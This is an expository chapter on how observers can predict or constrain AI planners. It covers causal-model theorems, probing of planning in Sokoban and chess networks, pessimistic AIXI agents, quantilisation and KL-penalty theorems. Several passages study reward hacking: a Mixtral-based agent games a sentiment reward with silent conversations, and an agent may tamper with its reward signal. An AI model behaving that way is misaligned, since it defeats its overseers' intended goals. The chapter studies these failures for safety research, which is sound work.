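Another result suggests that behaviour can reveal a great deal if the observer has seen enough of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however its designers built or trained it.

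The proof works by finding the point at which a change becomes large enough to alter the agent's decision. In the earlier delivery van example, the bridge route takes 12 minutes if the bridge is open and 29 in total if it is closed, while the tunnel takes 17, ignoring the toll. The van must choose before it knows whether the bridge is open, so it should take the tunnel once the chance of a closure exceeds 5/17, or about 29 per cent.

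Suppose the company tells the van that the city will close the bridge on a random share of days, and that the other days will be as usual. The company raises this share until the van switches to the tunnel, which happens at 20 per cent. If *r* is the chance of a closure on a usual day, the total chance at that point is 0.2 + 0.8*r*. Setting this equal to 5/17 gives an *r* of about 12 per cent. The company has inferred this figure from the van's choices, without querying the van or inspecting its map.

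With enough such changes, the same method recovers every causal relation that matters to the agent's utility, including relations between things the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt prove this in Theorem 1 for agents that always choose optimally, excluding a few finely balanced environments. Theorem 2 covers agents whose decisions fall slightly short of the best, and the error in the recovered model then grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also measured how the method's accuracy depended on the agent's shortfall in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

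This is consistent with the medical example, where the observer had seen the system in only one environment. Recovering the full causal model requires already knowing what the agent does after every change of the relevant kind, which is what that observer was trying to predict. The theorem is more useful for judging whether an agent can be robust. If the agent's training data do not determine which of two variables causes the other, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change to either.

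The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environmental conditions that determine its utility. The van example meets this assumption because the choice of route does not affect whether the bridge is open, but a robot that pushes pallets violates it by changing the warehouse. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

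The theorem still holds for planners with a limited search budget, because its condition concerns only how good their decisions are, but a limited budget may stop a planner from meeting that condition. The pizza-delivery planner in the experiments by Shen and colleagues had the exact rules and still crashed, because it could not search far enough ahead. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its choices might conclude that it lacked the correct rules for toll booths.

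### Extracting a model from a competent agent

In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent receives an instruction such as "go to the kitchen, then return to the charger". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the probabilities of the environment's responses from the choices of any agent that is competent at deep enough goals.

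Suppose a gate in the warehouse opens 70 per cent of the time when the robot presses a button. The observer asks the robot to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the gate open at most *r* times or having it open more than *r* times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than 40" when *r* is 40 and "at most 90" when *r* is 90. It switches at around 70, so the observer can infer the probability from the switching point.

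Let *P* be the true probability of a particular result, *n* the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. An agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves every goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent could. The error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the gate, this gives the following limits.

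| Greatest goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that stays within its failure rate on very deep goals must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. But the model can still miss rare events. If pushing the pallets breaks glass once in 100 attempts, the limit on the model's error for a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10 per cent is 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 chance of breakage. An agent can therefore stay within its failure rate without having learned that the glass ever breaks.

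The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions and nothing hidden from the agent. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so the theorem does not cover environments with irreversible changes, such as a warehouse where glass can break. However, the robot's beliefs about such accidents may be what the observer most wants to know.

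The observer must also be able to give the agent new goals and see its first move, so a passive record of its behaviour is not enough. MuZero pursues a single reward and does not take such goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that the proof needs on the order of *n* × |*A*| × |*S*|² goals, where *n* is the depth and |*A*| and |*S*| are the numbers of actions and states. With 20 states, five actions and a depth of 100, the proof needs about 200,000 goals.

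Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method on a random environment of that size. At every depth they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent became able to handle deeper goals.

Nayebi explains part of this by proving a version for agents that are competent only on average, including agents that choose at random. In this version, the upper limit on the average error has one part that shrinks as goals get deeper and another that never falls below the agent's average shortfall. Deeper goals therefore cannot remove all the uncertainty, because the agent may have done badly on exactly the goals that test one particular action. Nayebi also considers agents that cannot see the whole state. To do well on suitable tests, these agents must remember differences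 in their history that matter for prediction, but their doing well does not generally reveal the environment's underlying probabilities.

Even a perfect extracted model would not settle the medical example, because it would contain the probability of each combination of blood pressure and health after each treatment, which the observer already had. Richens and colleagues note that these probabilities usually do not show whether one part of a state causes another at the same moment. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. The observer also could not learn from the model what the agent believes about harm or fairness, which depend on what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Nayebi shows that knowing every action's effects does not generally determine this.

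A small search budget or a short horizon weakens the method because it limits the depth at which the planner is competent. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, no procedure can recover any part of the probabilities from its choices, even when those choices are perfect. A planner's choices may therefore reveal little about its model, even if the model is excellent. Richens and colleagues also give a version of the method that recovers the agent's own beliefs, true or not. In that version, δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best plan according to its own model, so it can represent a limited search. The observer still needs a guarantee that the search never falls too far short of that plan.

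### Many goals fit the same behaviour

All these results assume that the agent's goal is known, or at least closely related to something the observer can measure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat an agent's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into actions. They set no limit on how irrational the planner can be, so for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

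A planning agent drives a delivery van along the fastest route every morning. Its goal may be to arrive early and it plans well, or its goal may be to arrive late and it plans so badly that it always achieves the opposite. It may also have no goal, and a planner that produces the same route for every goal. Observing the agent in more towns does not show which explanation is correct, because each can account for whatever it does there.

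Preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour, as AIXI's universal prior does, does not rule out absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. For any reasonable choice of programming language, some absurd explanations are among the shortest. One pairs a planner that ignores its goal with a reward of zero. Another rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does, so its planner only has to take the action with the highest immediate reward. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the goal and the planning. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

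Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a person would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all the agent's biases. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that do not come from observing behaviour alone.

Their result concerns people, whose planning process nobody can write down. An observer usually knows more about an artificial planner. If its code runs tree search towards higher predicted reward, the observer can rule out the explanation with reversed planning and the one in which the planner ignores its goal. The observer is still uncertain about how much the search missed.

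That uncertainty can hide a difference in goals. Suppose two warehouse robots have always driven round the pallets. One has searched thoroughly and rates pushing the pallets below driving round them. The other is the robot from the earlier example, which would rate pushing higher but has too small a search budget to consider it. If the company gives both robots a faster computer, the first will keep driving round the pallets and the second will start pushing them.

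## Predicting a planner by reading or simulating its plans

An observer can tell the two robots apart by reading their search logs. The first robot's log contains many simulations of pushing the pallets, all rated lower than driving round them, while the second robot's log contains no simulations of pushing them.

With this kind of access, an observer can read the plan an agent has just computed and expect the agent to carry it out. The observer can also run a copy of the agent in a learned model of its environment and watch what the copy does. This second method also works for a learned policy, which has no explicit plan to read.

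An agent makes its plan using its own model, so reading the plan can show an observer the agent's next action even when that model is wrong. If the warehouse robot wrongly predicts that the pallets will slide, its plan still shows that it is about to push them, but not that they will jam. Running a copy of the robot in simulation relies instead on the observer's model, which must be accurate enough for the copy to encounter the same situations as the real robot.

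### A comparison in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested both methods in Sokoban, where an agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level impossible to finish. The researchers trained four kinds of agent.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What the predictor could read |
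|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search with a learned model | The most visited line of play |
| Thinker | A network that has learned how to plan with a learned model | All the imagined runs and a description of the search tree |
| DRC | A network with no explicit model, which computes for several rounds before each action | The network's activations in every round |
| IMPALA | An ordinary learned policy | The activations of one late layer |

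For each agent, the researchers trained a separate neural network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the agent's behaviour. In the first task, the network predicted the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In the second, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue, which had no effect on the game, and the network predicted whether the agent would stand on that tile within five steps.

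With 50,000 training steps, the predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40 per cent of the time when it knew only the current state and action. Reading the plan raised this to 87 per cent. If errors at different steps were independent, this would mean that accuracy on a single action rose from about 83 to 97 per cent, and that an observer reading the plan would still predict a whole forty-step route correctly only about a third of the time.

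Thinker's plans helped about as much as MuZero's. The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped moderately with predicting actions but did not help with predictions about the blue tile. Chung and colleagues suggest these networks did not represent the tile because it didn't affect their reward. The models in MuZero and Thinker did represent it, because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the whole screen. MuZero's designers did not train the original version this way, so an observer could still read its planned actions but would find their predicted results harder to read.

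The researchers then ran copies of DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned model and gave the results to the predictor. With these results, it predicted the two agents' actions and visits to the blue tile better than it had predicted MuZero's or Thinker's from their plans. The learned model was almost exact and the agents always took the action they rated most probable, so each copy behaved almost exactly like the original.

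### When the model is poor

An observer will rarely have such a good model of a new environment. Chung and colleagues therefore repeated the tests in three settings where the model was bound to make mistakes. The table gives examples of what went wrong.

| Change | Errors in the predicted screens |
|---|---|
| A much smaller model | A box passed through a wall, and the blue tile vanished |
| The game ignored a random quarter of the agent's actions | The agent gradually faded away |
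| The screen showed the agent up to one step from its true position | The agent vanished |

Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they came from plans than when they came from copied policies. Chung and colleagues explain that tree search can still make plans if it predicts rewards and values well, even if it gets other details of the future wrong. A copied policy has to act on the predicted screens, and its training may not have included any screens without an agent.

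For the blue tile, neither method consistently lost less accuracy. Knowing the agent's next five actions is little help if the model no longer tracks the tile accurately. An observer of the warehouse robot might therefore do best to read its planned actions and run them through a more accurate model than the robot's own.

A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers never ran copies of MuZero or Thinker, so some of the difference between the methods may come from differences between the agents. To choose its fifth action, such a copy would have to plan five more steps ahead, so the model would need to be accurate for ten steps. The tests with poor models also used only one trained agent of each kind.

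### Testing predictions in a new kind of environment

The predictor faced new levels in these tests, but they were the same kind of level, and Sokoban was the only game.

In a less familiar environment, the agent may abandon its plans more often. MuZero searches again after every action, so an unexpected result can change the rest of its plan. Suppose the warehouse robot plans to push the pallets and then drive through the gap. If the pallets jam, the observer's prediction for the remaining steps will be wrong. But the observer will still have predicted the push, which is the most important step to predict if there is glass behind the pallets.

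A true out-of-distribution test would train the agent and the predictor in one kind of environment, then test both, without retraining, in another. The new Sokoban levels might be larger, contain more boxes, or have boxes that slide until they hit something. In some, the best plan should require a manoeuvre that was never useful in training. The test should score predictions of the first action separately, since replanning can't affect that action. It should also compare the predictor with a simpler forecast, that the agent will follow the best plan for its goal, to measure how much reading the agent's own plan improves prediction.

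Even a good predictor may raise many false alarms, a risk Chung and colleagues mention. Suppose a robot is about to do something dangerous on one occasion in 1,000, and a predictor detects 87 per cent of these occasions but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Only about one in 12 of its alarms will be correct.

Other studies cover part of what an out-of-distribution test would need. Researchers tested trained networks on larger boards or in positions unlike their training games. They examined how the networks planned and whether the networks succeeded, but did not measure how well an observer could predict each action. These networks have no explicit search, so the researchers first had to find out whether the networks contained plans at all.

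### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC in 2019 and found that it solved more levels when it computed for a few extra steps before moving. This suggested that it was planning, although nobody had programmed it to.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. DRC has separate activations for each square of the board. One probe used a square's activations to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, and another used them to predict the direction from which the agent would next arrive there.

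Together, the predictions formed a map of arrows, usually connected into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route was blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. The map predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately as the network had more time to compute.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To test whether DRC used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. DRC normally took the short route. The researchers changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The table shows how often DRC solved the level by the long route when they made this change in its last layer.

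| Source of the change | Agent's route | Box's route |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random probe | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The researchers designed these levels to be simple, whereas Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. When they changed a box's planned direction, the network followed the change 49 per cent of the time on average. It often did not follow changes that would have made the level impossible to solve. In 82.5 per cent of cases, it followed a change to at least one of the three other directions. If they imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually made a better one.

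Taufeeque and colleagues also tried larger boards. The network's final layers accept only a 10 × 10 board, so the researchers replaced those layers with probes that read the next action directly. Without further training, this version solved 221 of 486 levels that fit the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both directions. On boards with one long zigzag corridor, it solved every size up to 15 × 15 and failed on anything larger, no matter how long it had to compute. An observer who had seen it plan well on small boards would have overestimated how well it would do on large ones.

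*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network builds its plans. Some sets of activations each represent movement in one direction. If a box's planned route moves right across a square, the network's weights extend the route to the next square on the right. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which can travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. Erasing the memory held in the 59 sets that represent routes lowered the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the memory in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

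These weights allow some predictions about levels the network has never seen. The weights that continue a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 kept longer routes stable. With this change, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, which has 16 times the area of its training boards.

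It is less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that it rates several plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this negative result. It may instead build one plan and repair it when it meets an obstacle. In that case, an observer would learn little by looking for rejected options, as in the warehouse robot's search log.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

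Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plans much like AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only its policy prior, which plays strongly without tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker network does not. Solving them probably requires considering the player's next move after the opponent's reply (the "follow-up move").

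Leela's network, like DRC, has separate activations for each square. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on it. They then copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original position. Copying the square where the follow-up move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive of the 61 squares not directly involved, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50 to only about 37 per cent.

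Another test blocked a single connection that carries information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square, which meant changing one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe also identified the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when the network had random weights.

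Jenner and colleagues tested only hard puzzles that the network solves, and only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares several lines.

An observer who knew about this look-ahead could still mispredict the network's move, because the network often finds a winning move and doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by working out which move the network would have chosen after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved by otherwise similar criteria. More than a fifth of the 8,648 were checkmates in two moves.

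Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the lost solutions and found that the look-ahead was still working. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its late layers biased it towards safe play. When they altered one late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

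These positions probably never came up in the network's training. When the researchers ran the search that generates its training data, an average of 93 per cent of the visits went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the winning move. Its preference for safe moves presumably worked well in its training games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake.

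The complete chess program can recover these moves with enough search. It needs more search than it would with a policy prior taken from the second-to-last layer, because it must first overcome the higher probability that the final layer gives to other moves. The researchers found lost solutions in several versions of Leela's network but tested the cause in only one.

### Whether training favours internal search

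Researchers had already disagreed about whether training tends to produce networks that search internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argued that it may, because training favours compact solutions. Storing a good response to every situation would take a network much more space than storing a goal and a general procedure for finding good responses. For example, a table with the best next turn for every trip between 1,000 junctions needs about a million entries, while a route-finding program needs only a map and a short list of instructions.

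The online essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that human programmers look for short programs to save their own time, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and computing time are already fixed. Any computation the network uses for search can't be used for better rules of thumb. The table gives the van's next turn in one step, while a route-finder may have to examine hundreds of junctions.

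The essay allows for exceptions in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. Its argument also applies only to processes that evaluate many candidates. A network could still pursue a goal without comparing plans, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth gave two further reasons to expect networks to search internally. Some rules of thumb for searching work on many kinds of problem, so a network can reuse them. A search procedure can also call itself to solve parts of a problem. For example, a planner routing a van across the country can find a route to a city on the way, then use the same procedure for the rest of the trip.

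Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". In the essay, it means only processes that evaluate many candidates, while Wentworth includes any general method that takes a goal and returns a plan. People solving a hard problem may consider only a few dozen complete solutions, so they search in his sense but hardly at all in the essay's. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers lack a clear idea of what search is or which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn.

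The experiments don't settle the question, because neither network is good evidence about what training produces in general. Sokoban levels resemble the random mazes that the essay treats as an exception. DRC also avoids much of the computation that search requires by extending many routes at once, and it may not compare complete plans. Leela's network learned to imitate the results of tree search, so its training favored look-ahead unusually strongly.

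Whether a network searches internally would affect how an observer should predict its behaviour far from its training data. If it does, the observer can treat it like any other planner and start from the best plan for its goal, which may not be the intended goal. If it relies on rules of thumb, its behaviour will depend on which rules the situation triggers. The essay suggests, as an intuition, that networks that search are more likely to fail catastrophically than equally capable networks that rely on rules of thumb.

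It also warns that a simple mechanism can be hard to predict. One of its examples is a rule that halves a whole number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in 10 steps, but from 27 it takes 111. The rule is simple, but nobody knows a general way to find the number of steps without in effect running it.

Finding a planning procedure inside a network may not be enough to predict what the network will do. Leela's network contains both look-ahead and a preference for safe moves, and either can determine its choice in an unfamiliar position. An observer who can run the network on that position can see what it chooses without knowing in advance which of the two will determine the choice.

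## Restricting a planner to plans it has evidence about

Designers can make a planner easier to predict by limiting what it may choose. If the warehouse robot never pushes a pallet until a person has pushed one, an observer can rule out a push before then without reading the robot's plans or simulating its search. Several designs set such limits, but they differ in what counts as evidence that a plan is safe.

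### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that weights world-models by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does, but does not average over all of them. It selects models in order of weight, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models and chooses the plan with the highest rating.

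In the earlier pallet example, driving round earns 0.5 per step. Pushing earns 0 per step for ever with probability *w*, and 1 per step for ever otherwise. AIXI pushes when *w* is below 0.5. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic robot pushes only when *w* is below 0.05, because at any higher *w* it keeps the model in which the shelves fall.

Such an agent would learn little by itself, so it can let a mentor choose an action. The mentor may be a person or a program that the designers trust. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if this exceeds its own worst-case rating by more than a random positive amount, or if its own rating is 0.

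Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the mentor would push. The robot then has a 35 per cent chance of drawing a case in which the short cut is safe and the mentor pushes. Handing over in that case is worth 1, while the robot's own plan is worth 0.5. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot hands over in a quarter of these cases, or about 9 per cent of the time. If the mentor pushes and the short cut is safe, the robot can use it from then on.

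The main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Here μ_E is a world-model that behaves like the real world until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and *w*(μ_E) is its starting weight. Until *E* happens, μ_E and the true model make the same predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights. The chance that the true model's weight ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, so μ_E's weight is also unlikely to fall far before *E* happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps μ_E in its set. Under μ_E, any action that causes *E* gets a rating of 0, so the agent picks another action or hands over to the mentor.

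Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the same kind of model kept AIXI in a bad routine, but here it stops the agent from causing accidents, without the designers having to describe them. For example, a pessimistic enough robot probably won't be the first to break the glass, even if nobody has told it that the glass is there.

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true world and every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory. Those limits must allow a program to tell whether *E* has happened. To conclude that *E* will probably never happen, the designers must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

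The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and describing *E* takes 10 more bits, μ_E starts with a weight of about 0.00001. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires a β of about 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which can raise the true model's weight.

This caution also applies to harmless events. With such a high β, the robot will avoid its first use of a new conveyor just as it avoids its first collision, if both take about as many bits to describe. It will therefore probably ask for help often in a new building. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero, but they can't say how long this takes. Nobody could run the agent except with a very simple set of models.

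The agent's behaviour can also drift from the mentor's. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. At every level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally and without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism would discourage an agent from interfering with its reward signal. In the earlier example, honest work earned 0.8 per step and a failed attempt to interfere lost one step's reward. AIXI would try interfering once it gave the signal hypothesis a weight of 0.04. The pessimistic robot values an attempt at 0.792, which is what it would be worth if the reward really depends on the parcels. This is less than 0.8, so the robot keeps working. With β at 0.95, it would try interfering only if it gave the signal hypothesis a weight above 0.95.

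### Newer conservative versions of AIXI

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a similarly cautious agent that averages over its models. The agent assigns some probability to any new event bringing a very low reward, −*L*, from then on. It defers to a mentor when the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below.

Suppose the robot's usual route is closed and every remaining plan involves something new. If the robot assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the new thing bringing a reward of −5,000 per step for ever, this alone lowers the plan's value by 5, and the robot hands over control. When the usual route is open, the robot can avoid the risk by driving round the new thing.

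The paper also bounds how much of the mentor's time the agent uses, which Cohen and Hutter could do only in the limit. Over *T* steps, the agent lets the mentor explore for on the order of *T*^(2/3) log *T* steps, on average. A run 1,000 times as long therefore needs somewhat more than 100 times as much exploration. The number of steps on which the agent hands control to the mentor for safety stays below a constant, however long the agent runs.

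A real agent would have to approximate the ideal predictor behind these results. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows how much can go wrong. For infinitely many environments, the extra prediction error can be on the order of

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

where η is the error that training allows, κ depends on how well training covered the planner's behaviour, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. At 20 bits, the last factor is already about a million. Rare situations cause a related problem. If a history had a one in a million chance of coming up in training, a small average error can hide an error a million times as large after that history. A planner may seek out such histories if its model is too optimistic about them.

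Suwandi calculates how far the agent's expected value must be from the threshold for the approximate agent to hand over when the ideal one would. A counterexample shows that even an approximation that always hands over at the right moments may fail to avoid the events the ideal agent avoids.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than total reward. This extension leads to imprecise probability, a theory in which an agent's beliefs need not give an event an exact probability. An agent can act on such beliefs by planning for the worst of several models, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

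### Choosing at random among the better trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that does not require the agent to know where its ratings are wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method, called quantilisation. The designers start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best-rated ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one of them at random.

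If the agent keeps a fraction *q* of the trusted distribution, any action becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely. The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, even if its ratings don't account for harm at all. If *q* is 0.1, for example, the expected harm is at most 10 times as high.

Suppose that on one trip in 1,000, human drivers choose a plan that involves pushing pallets, and that each push causes £10,000 of damage. The robot's ratings don't account for the damage and rank pushing highest. The ratings of the drivers' plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

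| Fraction kept | Average rating | Chance of pushing | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 | £10 |
| Best 10% | 0.95 | 1 in 100 | £100 |
| Best 1% | 0.995 | 1 in 10 | £1,000 |
| Best 0.1% | 0.9995 | Certain | £10,000 |

Most of the improvement in rating comes from the first step down the table, but each step multiplies the damage by ten, and the last row is as dangerous as ordinary planning.

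Taylor showed that quantilisation is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way. According to the online essay *when to use quantilization*, that result applies if the ratings leave out only costs, not benefits, and the trusted people rarely make the mistakes that the ratings leave out. If the drivers pushed pallets on every tenth trip, even a robot that copied them exactly would cause £1,000 of damage per trip on average.

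MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly when the same choice comes up repeatedly, because the factor of 1/*q* can apply again each time. If a dangerous manoeuvre takes six actions in a row, each of which drivers choose one time in ten, drivers will complete it about one time in a million. A robot that keeps the best 10 per cent of actions at every step could complete it every time. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but good long plans may then be too rare in the distribution for the robot to find.

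The result also depends on where the distribution comes from. A very accurate model of one driver might put nearly all its probability on a single route, leaving the robot few plans to choose from. A distribution based on one building may contain no good plans for a new one. A loosely specified distribution may include dangerous actions that no driver would take.

### Penalising departures from an imitator

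Developers of language models commonly use a penalty instead of a cut-off. They train a model to imitate human text, then train it further for reward while penalising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator. AlphaZero's search in effect applies a similar penalty. A quantiliser that keeps the best tenth of its distribution has a KL divergence from that distribution of about 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

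Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty is unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. Training can make the imitator give enough probability to everything the trusted people do, but it may still give some probability to things they would never do. If drivers never push pallets and the imitator pushes them 1 per cent of the time, a planner that also does so 1 per cent of the time incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

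Their theorem concerns a situation *E* that has never come up before. However safely the trusted people have behaved, there is a policy with nearly the highest achievable utility whose total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

The first two terms are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the utility function and recognise *E*. The third is the length of a program for a number that combines the target utility *v* with the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant *d* accounts for the length of the code for the search and a few other instructions. The proof has four steps.

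1. Take any model of how the trusted people act. Build a second model that acts the same way until *E* happens and then follows a near-optimal policy for the utility function.
2. The second program is longer by at most the sum above. Call it Δ. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight.
3. Until *E* happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of training data changes the ratio of their weights.
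4. When *E* happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight predicts the near-optimal policy. A planner can adopt that policy for a total penalty of at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 30 bits and the agent takes 10,000 actions, the penalty averages 0.003 bits per action. An observer monitoring each action's divergence might see one unusual stretch and then almost no divergence.

More training data helps only by covering simple situations that would otherwise be new to the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

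The theorem shows that such a policy fits within the penalty, but a particular planner may not find it. The argument also assumes that very high utility requires harmful behaviour, and the policy is harmful only if that is true. A limit on total variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities differ, is worse than the KL penalty. Under that limit, only the actions that maximise the flawed utility become more likely, even if the agent has a perfect copy of the trusted people.

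### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to write the teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's side. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The agent could depart from the unmodified model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

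An empty reply scores 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to get into a pattern in which the teacher and student both said nothing. Continuing the pattern then used little more. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Another language model compared pairs of conversations, with these results.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
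| Original model v. 10-nat agent | 85% v. 15% | 71% v. 29% |
| Original model v. 20-nat agent | 89% v. 11% | 96% v. 4% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82% v. 18% | 86% v. 14% |

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make an event certain even if the imitator gives it a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the imitator overestimated the probability of this simple behaviour and that the agent exploited the error. Making conversations longer without raising the total budget did not make the silences less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it made them more frequent.

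These agents were learned policies, so the experiment doesn't show what a search-based planner would do with the same budget. The theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. The experiment didn't test this step of the argument, because silence is simple for a different reason.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it.

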